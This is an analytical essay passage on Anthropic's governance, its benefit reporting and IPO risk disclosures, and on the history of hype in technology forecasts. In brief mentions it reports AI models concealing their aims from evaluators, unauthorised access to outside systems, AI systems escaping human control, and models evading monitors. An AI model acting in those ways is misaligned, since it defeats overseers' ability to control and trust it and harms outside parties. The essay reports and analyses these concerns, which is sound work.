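At Anthropic, the Trust's five trustees act together through a single share, called Class T, which carries votes but no right to profits. Anthropic (2026) stressed that the trustees own no stake in the company when it announced that former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke had joined them. Anthropic states in the prospectus that the Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board. Ortutay explains that the Trust fills three of the seven seats by itself. Ordinary shareholders fill another three, but the founders have a special share with 50.1% of the votes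 for those seats. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but it needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control to appoint or remove that director.

The Trust therefore has a majority only while the founders accept its choice for the seventh seat. If they reject that choice, it has three of the seven seats. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will gain control of the company only when enough founders have left.

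| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Body that guards the mission | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Directors it can choose alone | All | Three of seven |
| Who can sue or intervene over the mission | Larger shareholders and two attorneys general | Larger shareholders |
| Main weakness | Nearly the same people run both bodies | Founders and employees together can overrule it |

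The history of such bodies is short and discouraging. Fried and Idan Reiter, in a paper that Gioino summarises, found only three profit-making businesses that had given guardians of a mission power over investors. The first was the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. In 2021 its independent directors decided to end the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Its parent company, Unilever, lost billions in market value, and in 2022 it overruled the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights.

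In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman, reportedly in part because of concerns about safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took him back. The directors who had worried most about safety then lost their seats. They had the legal right to dismiss him, but that right gave them little control over the company if the staff could take their skills to another company.

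Fried regards Anthropic's design, the third, as better because its guardians are weaker. When he and Reiter wrote, a large enough majority of investors could abolish the Trust, and Fried expected that threat to keep it from going too far. The lawyers who designed the Trust intended this check. Their *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the investors' power as "a kind of failsafe" and the arrangement as a "modest experiment". They also made the required majority grow over time, because commitment would matter more as the technology became more powerful.

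Fried's argument may reassure investors, but it is less reassuring for the public. The Trust is supposed to matter when safety is expensive, which is when others have most reason to overrule it. Employees are a further risk. OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023, and many employees at Anthropic, as at OpenAI, own shares whose value depends on growth. Three cases are too few to show that mission guardians always fail, but in none of them did a guardian stop a profitable product on safety grounds and make the decision last.

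### The Public Benefit Report as evidence

Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has served the public benefit and the people it affects. The company chooses its own standards and does not have to publish the result. Anthropic has gone further by publishing a report, which it plans to repeat every year. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's president, Daniela Amodei, tells readers not to take its progress "on faith" and promises "concrete proof". The company divides its mission into five aims, and Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* page defines success for each:

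1. Developers can build and release powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm.
2. AI developers everywhere follow safe practices, with support from industry norms and enforcement by law.
3. Democracies lead in AI and use it to serve the public better and promote peace.
4. AI brings unprecedented economic growth, which empowers every person to pursue a good life.
5. AI's benefits reach people everywhere, and its opportunities are widely spread.

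These definitions improve on "long-term benefit" because some of them could clearly fail. A severe and irreversible accident would count against the first, and a lasting slump against the fourth. But none has a date or a number, and most depend on what governments and rival companies do. If AI developers elsewhere became more careful, it would be hard to tell how much Anthropic had contributed.

The aims can also conflict. Anthropic supports controls on exports of AI chips and does not sell to companies based in China. The company may have good reasons for these policies, and they may help democracies keep their lead, but they also keep some benefits, at least for a time, from people in China, who are part of "humanity" too.

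The proof is easier to judge if we separate activities (what people did), outputs (what they produced) and outcomes (what changed in people's lives). The foreword's main examples divide roughly as follows.

| Example from the foreword | Kind | What would show a wider benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic asked 81,000 users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI | Activity | Whether they got it |
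| Claude designed new proteins that bind to a target, an early step in making a drug | Output | Patients who recover because of such a drug |
| The World Health Organization's Africa office writes an Ebola report in under an hour instead of up to a day | Output | Fewer infections or deaths |
| Dashboards made from clinic records in Burkina Faso revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases | Output | More patients treated in time |
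| Security workers used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious software flaws | Output | Fewer successful attacks |
| A Colombian worker had time to cook with their mother | Outcome for one person | A comparison across many users |

Outputs are still useful evidence. The dashboards also showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. The aid team is now investigating the difference, and lives may depend on what it finds. But most of the examples report outputs without showing whether people benefited, and the one clear outcome is an anecdote. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, likewise criticises Anthropic's benefit disclosures for describing effort rather than results.

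A month before the share sale, Anthropic also committed 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholders' approval, in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1 trillion, the first commitment would be worth $50 billion. A rise to $1.5 trillion could take the fund to 7%, or $105 billion. The company suggests spending the money on large donations or direct payments to people, perhaps including workers who lose out because of AI. But the company owns the fund, and the later additions are optional. The fund also grows fastest when Anthropic does, so it gives the company no financial reason to slow down.

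### What the company told investors

The prospectus describes a much more dangerous technology. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages cover risks, and that Anthropic warns that advanced AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and could progress beyond the company's ability to evaluate new models and make them safe.

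Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picks out more specific warnings. Anthropic's models increasingly do its research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model could damage that work. The models have also become better at concealing their aims, so the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline". A catastrophe might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Nolan also reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

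The Public Benefit Report's foreword doesn't contradict these warnings, because AI can already have brought benefits and still pose a future danger. But a claim that AI will do more good than harm has to account for both. For example, the foreword counts the software flaws that defenders found with Claude, while the prospectus notes that attackers already use AI to find flaws too. Knowing whether AI has made software safer overall would require measuring both effects together.

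Under the middle assumptions in Charles Jones's model, faster growth alone would not justify a risk as high as Amodei's estimate. The case for going ahead would depend on large medical gains, and the protein designs are an early and uncertain sign of those.

The length of the warnings is weak evidence of how likely disaster is, because companies have a legal incentive to list many risks. If a company leaves an important risk out of a prospectus and its shares fall when the risk becomes known, investors who bought them can sue without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Adding one more risk takes little effort and may defeat such a lawsuit later, so lawyers include even remote ones. Vague promises of benefit, such as "long-term benefit of humanity", are legally safer than specific ones, such as a forecast of cures by 2035, because American courts usually treat general optimism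 as something no reasonable investor would rely on.

People who own no shares have no comparable right to a list of risks. If a product injures them, they can sue, but they must first learn of the harm and then show who caused it. A company therefore has a strong reason to describe harm to others when it might lead to lawsuits, regulation or lost sales, and a much weaker reason when the harm would affect only other people. Chakravorti found this pattern in the prospectus, which covers job losses and rogue AI as possible costs to Anthropic. The prospectus mentions people's excessive reliance on AI once and never mentions their loss of skills.

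Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover harms to everyone else. It would list, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. He draws on a register of 103 AI risks that he created, so he has some interest in promoting it. His examples, such as a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, illustrate kinds of harm but do not show that Claude caused them. Still, his proposal would fill a gap. Recent lawsuits over AI systems that escaped human control, described in *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), may also fill part of it, since each successful claim makes shareholders bear the cost of harm to outsiders.

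### If someone will build it anyway

Why would people who put the chance of destroying humanity at 10% or more build the technology? Anthropic's answer compares it with other developers. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI soon, whatever this company does.
2. This company is more careful than the one that would otherwise lead.
3. By leading, it can make the result safer, partly through its influence on rivals.
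4. Joining the race does not add enough speed or pressure to cancel that gain.
5. The company will stay careful when care becomes expensive.

It follows that the world is better off with the company in the race. It does not follow that powerful AI will do more good than harm, and a simple calculation shows the difference. Let R be the risk of catastrophe if a rival leads, r the lower risk if the careful company leads, and q the chance that it leads. Let t be the amount by which its example reduces a rival's risk, and s the risk that its entry adds by speeding up the race. The company then lowers the total risk by

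q × (R − r) + (1 − q) × t − s

Suppose R is 20%, r is 10%, q is 30%, and the company has no influence on its rivals. Joining then reduces the total risk as long as s, the risk added by speed, is less than three percentage points. If the company's example also makes its rivals safer by two points, joining remains worthwhile until s exceeds 4.4 points. But even with that influence and no added speed, the remaining risk is 15.6%, so the company would have reduced the risk without giving anyone a reason to want the technology.

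A company that overestimates its own carefulness can also misjudge how joining the race would affect the total risk. Suppose three groups each believe they would be ten points safer than the others, expect a 30% chance of leading, and add one point of risk by joining. Each calculates that joining will lower the total risk by two points. If they are equally careful and all three join, the risk rises from 20% to 23%.

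Something like this may have happened with OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people probably could not stop the development of AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google built it first. They and others founded OpenAI that year, and in 2021 people who thought OpenAI too careless founded Anthropic. The same reasoning had produced two more leading developers, and AI development became harder to stop as people acted on the belief that they couldn't stop it. Google and others would probably have continued anyway, so this history does not prove that either company made matters worse, but it does show that nobody can treat the pace of the race as fixed.

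There is some evidence that careful behaviour spreads among developers. Anthropic published a policy tying its safeguards to its models' capabilities in September 2023, and within eight months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published comparable ones. Governments were asking for such policies at the time, so Anthropic cannot take all the credit. Anthropic may also have made it easier for others to promise less when it later dropped its promise to pause even if other developers did not.

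The evidence on speed is less favourable. According to Mowshowitz, the central business plan in Anthropic's prospectus is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. It has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, and it would agree to slow development only if the whole industry did. A company acting on that plan pushes its competitors to hurry, though without it, some of its money and customers would have gone to those competitors.

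In October, Amodei defended Anthropic's strategy in a reply, reproduced by Mowshowitz, to complaints from Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI safety. Calvin objected to a leaked draft bill in which Anthropic proposed overriding much of state AI law. He also objected to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' attacks on outside systems were best understood as the result of misconfiguration. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled both matters better. The letter is especially relevant to the argument from trust, because outsiders must rely on the company to report its own failures accurately.

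### The case against Anthropic as the careful developer

On 18 November 2026, the day before the share sale, the Center for AI Safety and its allies published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". The signatories also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), describes the organisers' target as the gap between the company's image and its conduct.

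More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks, who both work for the organisation behind the statement. Hart signed, as did the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster technological progress, signed too. People who want AI to slow down or speed up can both dislike a company that predicts disaster, seeks regulation and builds the technology anyway. Their agreement shows how widely people distrust Anthropic's image, but they would probably disagree about what it should do instead. A few signatories run their own AI companies.

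The statement addresses only part of the comparative argument. It presents Anthropic and its rivals as part of the same race, and singles out Anthropic because of how the company describes itself. A company can be unsafe and still be safer than its rivals. But if the signatories are right that Anthropic weakens its commitments under pressure, the fifth premise is doubtful, and Anthropic's safety advantage may shrink as the stakes rise.

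Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". One possible reason is that the danger depends on capability as well as care, so a fairly careful company that is far ahead may be more dangerous than a careless one that is far behind. However, Adler was reporting other people's opinions, and nobody has surveyed researchers to find out how common this view is.

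Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company remains true to its vision and its "race to the top" on safety. Its best evidence is that it lost business by refusing to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War later labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

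The political scientist Sarah Kreps told Ortutay that the real test of such a company comes when serving the public benefit requires a sacrifice. By that standard, the refusal is better evidence than anything in the Public Benefit Report's foreword. It shows that the founders would give up money and official favour over particular uses of the technology, but not that they would give up the lead their strategy depends on.

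### After the share sale

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters that day, demanding a ban on AI that improves itself. One of them was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the company in September over safety. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the close of trading that day, but by 28 November its value had fallen towards $1 trillion.

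Outside shareholders who are unhappy about this cannot take control of the board, because the founders hold 50.1% of the ordinary votes. They are more likely to affect the company through its staff, who now number more than 5,000. Former employees told Nolan that the company has at times struggled to keep its original concern with safety as it grew. If the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, the strength of that check depends partly on whom the company hires and how much those people worry about a falling share price.

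Gadinis is more hopeful about the effects of going public. He told Ortutay that investors will ask many questions and that Anthropic will answer them, because securities law requires it and because the company wants their trust. The public will probably learn more about Anthropic as a result. But investors mostly ask about what could affect the value of their shares, so they may take little interest in harms that affect only other people.

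## How promises of benefit win support before there is evidence

Investors paid $81.3 billion for Anthropic's shares in November, largely because of what they expected AI to do later. Most new technologies need money before they have results, so the people seeking it describe the results in advance. When many others believe the description, their belief can look like evidence that it is right. To judge whether the belief is evidence, we need to know how promises spread and how often past ones came true.

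### How a promise turns into a requirement

Researchers call the study of such promises the sociology of expectations. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes it as looking at the future instead of into it. Like vision assessors, Brown and Michael ask what people are using a forecast for now, not whether it will come true. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) is a journal editorial introducing the field.

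One of its main ideas comes from the sociologist Harro van Lente, who in the 1990s studied a research project at the company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology and the worldwide race for high-definition television. He argued that promises turn into requirements, in a cycle that runs roughly as follows:

1. Supporters make a broad promise, which attracts interest and money.
2. Funders, companies and regulators turn the promise into specific targets.
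3. Researchers work towards the targets, and others judge them by their progress.
4. Supporters strengthen, qualify or withdraw the promise, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose a laboratory promises membranes that will make clean water cheaply. A ministry pays for the work and sets a target price, and a company starts to design a plant that needs the membranes. The laboratory now has to meet the target, and the ministry and the company have their own reasons to want the work to continue. They may cite the original promise to justify continuing it, although nobody has learned anything new about the membranes.

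In principle the third step tests the promise, but supporters can often explain a failure without giving the promise up. Pesch (2019), in *Democracy versus innovation*, observes that when a technology fails, its supporters blame too little money, too much legislation, or a society that was not ready. They are sometimes right, but if they explain every failure this way, no result can count against the promise.

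### Making a promise come true, and making it popular

A promise can help bring about its own success. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Chip makers and their suppliers came to treat his forecast as a timetable, because any company that missed it would fall behind, and their investment helped keep it true. Something similar may be happening with AI. A language model's loss falls predictably as computing power rises, so a promise that raises money for data centres helps developers build better models.

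A promise can also gain supporters without gaining evidence. Suppose one in five technologies will work, and an investor who examines them funds 80% of those that will work and 60% of those that won't. If we learn that this investor has funded a particular technology, its chance of working rises from 20% to 25%. If ten such investors examined it independently and all funded it, the chance would be about 82%. But if nine of them funded it only because the first one had, their decisions add no evidence, and the chance is still 25%. Their money may then improve the technology's prospects, but only if it lacked money.

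A promise that helps bring about a technology may still not bring the predicted benefit. Moore's forecast helped to produce faster chips, but whether they made people better off depended on how people used them. Attention to one technology can also draw support away from others. In the 1980s, public discussion of automation focused mainly on industrial robots. Programmable logic controllers, the electronic devices that run factory machinery, got much less attention, though they arguably mattered more.

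The economist Albert Hirschman defended exaggeration in 1967. He thought that people who knew how hard a project would be might never start it, and that people already committed to one would find solutions to unexpected problems. This must happen sometimes, but people are more likely to tell such stories about projects that succeeded, and the argument ignores what else the money could have paid for.

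### The trillion-dollar nanotechnology market

In March 2001 the US National Science Foundation published a report on the social implications of nanotechnology, the control of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. The report forecast a $1 trillion market by 2015. Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology market forecasts* (2010) called this figure the "standard justification" for requests to fund nanotechnology projects. Consultancies soon made higher forecasts, with Cientifica estimating $2.95 trillion for 2015 and Lux Research $2.9 trillion for 2014.

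Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* explains that the later forecasts were so large because they included the full price of any product that contained some nanotechnology. If a $100 dose of a drug contained ten cents' worth of nanomaterial, Cientifica counted $100. Lux would count the price of a whole car if one component contained nanoparticles. Lux expected sales of the materials themselves to reach about $3.6 billion in 2010, roughly 0.2% of the $1.5 trillion it forecast for everything nanotechnology affected that year.

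Cientifica disclosed its method in the text, but few people who read a headline read that far. The white paper, as Nanowerk quotes it, also gave the NSF's forecast as 200 million workers, when the original estimate was two million. In *The Nanotechnology “Industry”*, Harper wrote that Cientifica had always said no such industry existed.

Whether the forecast came true depends on what one counts. Roco (2011), who worked at the NSF and had chaired the government's nanotechnology committee, put the world market at about $250 billion in 2009 in *The long view of nanotechnology development*. PCI Magazine's *Market Report on Emerging Nanotechnology Now Available* reported Lux's finding that revenue from products containing nanotechnology exceeded $1 trillion in 2013. On that count the forecast came true two years early, although if both estimates measured the same thing, the market must have grown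 by 41% a year between 2009 and 2013. IEEE Spectrum's *Sales Figures for Nanomaterials Constitute Just One Economic Metric of Nanotechnology* describes a narrower forecast of $26 billion for 2015, about a fortieth of the $1 trillion forecast, and argues that the two kinds of figure are useful for different purposes.

None of these figures measures benefit. Measuring what nanotechnology contributed to the $100 drug would require comparing it with the older version, which lacks the nanomaterial. If patients would have done almost as well on that version, the gain is small whatever the price. Harper concludes in *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?* that most often an established industry quietly improved something it already made. So nanotechnology was useful, but readers of the forecasts would have expected a new industry.

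### The return on the Human Genome Project

The forecast for nanotechnology came before the results, but estimates of benefit can also go wrong afterwards, when people use a past success to support the next request for funding. The Human Genome Project, which mapped the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA, finished in 2003. Battelle (2011), a research organisation, estimated that the federal government's investment of $3.8 billion, or $5.6 billion in 2010 prices, had helped generate $796 billion of economic output, a return of 141 to 1. The study was paid for by the foundation of Life Technologies, a company that sells sequencing machines.

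Battelle used an input-output model, which estimates how spending in one industry leads to spending in others. The model adds up three kinds of spending: the government's payments to a laboratory, the laboratory's purchases of supplies, and the wages that employees of the laboratory and its suppliers spend elsewhere.

| Where the output came from | Output, $ billion in 2010 prices | Share of total |
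|---|---|---|
| Federal spending on the project itself, 1988–2003 | 16.8 | 2% |
| Later federal spending on genomics, 2004–2010 | 21.5 | 3% |
| Genomics companies and part of the drug industry's research, 1993–2010 | 757.9 | 95% |

The project's own spending therefore produced about $3 of output per dollar. The model would have produced the same figure if the scientists had discovered nothing, because it counts only their spending.

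The other $138 of the return comes almost entirely from the third row. Battelle credited the project with the whole output of companies that worked mainly in genomics, and with a share of drug companies' research that rose from 3% to 20%. Industry leaders told Battelle that the field would hardly have advanced without the project. But at least some of the industry would probably have existed anyway, since the companies Battelle counted already employed about 15,000 people in 1993, ten years before the project finished, and a private company, Celera, produced its own draft of the genome at about the same time as the project did.

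Drake's *What is the Human Genome Worth?* reports a more basic objection from the economist Bruce Weinberg, who said that the wages of people who sequenced the genome are costs of the project, not benefits. Martin Grueber, who co-wrote the study, replied that the model was the best way to get a broad picture. He accepted that the government could have spent the money in other ways, but said the study had not examined those alternatives. Weinberg thought the project's real benefits, for example to health, were probably enormous but much harder to measure.

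Levitan (2015), in *Obama Juices the Genome Numbers*, points out that Battelle counted the government's costs only up to 2003 but the gains up to 2010. Adding the later federal research from Battelle's tables raises the cost to $12.9 billion and cuts the return to 62 to 1. Battelle's 2013 update, which Life Technologies also helped pay for, made a similar correction and got about 66 to 1. In *Did the human genome project really have a trillion dollar impact?* (2013), the economist Julia Lane objected that the update still credited the project with every activity that had any connection to the genome. Jones and Summers, who tried to measure what society gained rather than how much money changed hands, put the return on American research as a whole at about $13 per dollar before making adjustments.

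President Obama cited the study in his 2013 State of the Union address. According to The Scientist's *The Payoff of Big Science*, he then announced a project to study the brain "with the promise of similar returns on investment". In January 2015, a year and a half after the update had more than halved the estimate, he was still quoting a return of $140 for each dollar.

### From promising findings to treatments in use

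A fairer way to check promises is to collect them when people make them and see what happens. Hindsight and TRACES worked backwards from successful inventions. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) instead started with 101 articles, published from 1979 to 1983 in six leading basic-science journals, that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease, and looked for the results up to October 2002.

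| Stage | Findings that reached it |
|---|---|
| Article promises a treatment or means of prevention | 101 |
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 |
| In extensive use for the licensed purpose | 1 |

Most of the promises were never tested in a published randomised trial, so nobody had shown they were false. A finding that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years was unlikely to lead to one later. Findings with an author from industry moved to human trials about eight times as fast. Companies may pick the best findings, or their money may speed up the work, but the study does not show which.

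The count may somewhat understate the benefits of this research. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites a median of 24 years from a discovery to the first highly cited human study, which is longer than Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues could follow the articles they studied. Some of the findings may also have helped medicine in ways the articles did not promise, and one widely used treatment could be worth more than all 101 pieces of research cost. Still, a patient who read one of these articles in 1980 and expected the treatment to be widely used by 2002 would have had about a 1% chance of being right.

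The promises that go forward are not always the ones with better evidence. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a review of 1,026 drugs tested on animals with strokes. The drugs that advanced to human trials had reduced brain damage in animals by about as much as the drugs that did not advance.

### "Deep hype" and AGI

Each article in that study promised something that doctors could recognise if it arrived. Promises about AGI are harder to check, and *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that this helps to explain AGI's appeal. Ordinary hype surrounds a product or breakthrough and fades when people are disappointed. In what the paper calls *deep hype*, supporters promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite time. Such a promise is "nearly impossible to verify in the present", so support can last much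 longer.

The paper lists nine kinds of uncertainty that keep the promise alive. Four of them concern AGI itself:

- **Definition.** If nobody agrees on what AGI is, supporters can present almost any progress as a step towards it.
- **Uses.** A specific product like insulin either works or fails, but people can hope for different things from a technology that might do anything. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has spoken of curing terrible diseases, finding new sources of energy and colonising the galaxy.
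- **Timing.** AGI seems close enough to need money now, but far enough away that its absence is no embarrassment.
- **Value.** AGI has no settled business model, which suits venture capitalists, who accept many losses in the hope of a few enormous gains.

The other five concern AGI's consequences for government, the economy, international rivalry, human survival and ethics. Here people can be moved to fund AGI by fear as readily as by hope. For example, a government that expects a rival to build AGI has a reason to pay for its own.

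The evidence consists of public statements, documents and the sums that investors paid. In April 2025, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, then the largest funding round by any private technology start-up. The evidence supports the first two points well, since OpenAI has used definitions of AGI that could give different answers, and Hassabis's list is very broad. The statements about timing fit the theory less well. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. In 2025 Hassabis said it would begin to happen in 2030, so the date had moved by about two years in fourteen. Sam Altman wrote in September 2024 of superintelligence in "a few thousand days", which means between 2030 and the end of 2032 if he meant two or three thousand. Anyone will be able to check these predictions fairly soon, although the result may depend on the definition they use.

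A collection of quotations cannot show that vagueness caused the investment. Showing that would require comparing AGI with equally vague technologies that failed to raise money. Investors may have put money in because hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT. The paper also gets at least one sequence of events wrong. It says a public letter calling for a pause in AI development came six days after Altman's Senate testimony on 16 May 2023, but it dates the letter to 22 March, before the testimony.

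The theory's criticism of AGI applies in much the same way to the theory itself. Under the theory, hopes and fears about AGI, like support for regulation and opposition to it, are all ways for technology leaders to gain influence, so it is hard to think of anything a developer could say that would count against the theory.

A promise that serves its makers may still be true. Drug companies profit from saying that their drugs work, and some of the drugs do work. The paper calls AGI "almost entirely speculative", but AI developers have since delivered much of the capability they promised. An AI system has disproved the unit-distance conjecture, and Claude Mythos Preview can carry out multi-stage attacks on computer networks. A sceptic who dismissed such promises in 2020 because the companies stood to gain would have been badly wrong about capabilities.

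### Which benefits people have measured

Developers' record on capabilities is a reason to take their next capability forecast seriously. It is a much weaker guide to benefits, which depend on what people do with the systems. Researchers have already observed some of what the main promises describe, but the rest still lies ahead.

| Promise | Observed so far | Still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Help with everyday tasks | American users value chatbots at $124.50 a month on average, though half would give them up for about $11 | The net effect, including on people who do not use them |
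| More productive work | Programmers submit about 2.5 times as many pull requests and make 1.3 times as many releases | Software that more people use, and similar gains in other jobs |
| Faster science | New mathematical results that experts have checked | A faster pace across science as a whole |
| Cures and longer lives | Protein designs that bind to a target, as in Anthropic's Public Benefit Report | Patients who recover and deaths that treatment prevents |
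| Abundance for everyone | No measured effect on the promised scale | Much cheaper goods and widely shared gains |

The first of the observed benefits is already worth billions of dollars a year. But the observed benefits are mostly in the upper rows, and the strongest arguments for taking risks with AGI depend on the lower ones. Charles Jones's model, for example, justifies a large risk mainly through longer lives. The protein designs are at an earlier stage than the 27 findings that reached a randomised trial, so the medical record gives some idea of how far they have to go. AI might make the later stages faster or more reliable, which developers could try to show.

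### Applying the same scrutiny to predictions of disaster

Warnings about AI also win support before there is evidence. People predict a catastrophe, governments set up institutes to prevent it, and the institutes then need tests, staff and more funding. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) argues that AI companies benefit from this, because their leaders race to build a superintelligence while warning that it could destroy humanity, and so present themselves as its indispensable guardians. The paper calls such warnings "politics masked as predictions" and argues that they distract people from present harms, such as the software that controls warehouse workers' movements.

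The companies' self-interest doesn't show whether the danger is real or whether AGI will cure diseases. It also doesn't explain many of the warnings. The people who protested outside Anthropic's headquarters, for example, wanted a ban that would hurt the company. Campaigners have interests too, such as donations and attention, but these differ from a developer's. As for distraction, O'Sullivan gives examples of governments concentrating on extreme risks but does not measure whether they would otherwise have done more for warehouse workers. The EU's AI Act covers both everyday uses and extreme risks, so legislators do not have to choose between them.

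The record of predicted harms is also mixed. OpenAI saw no strong evidence of the misuse it had feared from GPT-2. But researchers had long warned that AI systems might act outside the limits people set for them, and Anthropic's models did so in the four cases of unauthorised access. These cases make the general worry more credible, but they fall far short of human extinction, just as a protein that binds to its target falls far short of a cure.

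People who predict disaster can shield their predictions from failure as easily as optimists can. If nothing terrible happens, they can say that the systems were not yet powerful enough, or that people avoided the danger because they listened. Either explanation may be true. To make such a prediction testable, a forecaster would have to predict something that can be observed earlier, such as how often models of a certain ability will try to evade their monitors, and say what result would reduce the fear.

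A prediction of disaster can also help to cause one. For example, OpenAI was created partly to keep Google from building advanced AI first, and this added a new competitor. Comparing AGI to nuclear weapons could similarly lead governments to cut back on safety so they can build AGI sooner.

Predictions of disaster can justify action on weaker evidence than predictions of benefit. People can wait for proof that a cure works before they rely on it, though some patients will die in the meantime, but nobody can wait for proof of extinction. Homeowners similarly buy insurance against fires that will probably never happen. The case for precautions doesn't depend on the disaster being likely, so a person can support strict precautions against AGI and still think that the most confident warnings go well beyond the evidence.
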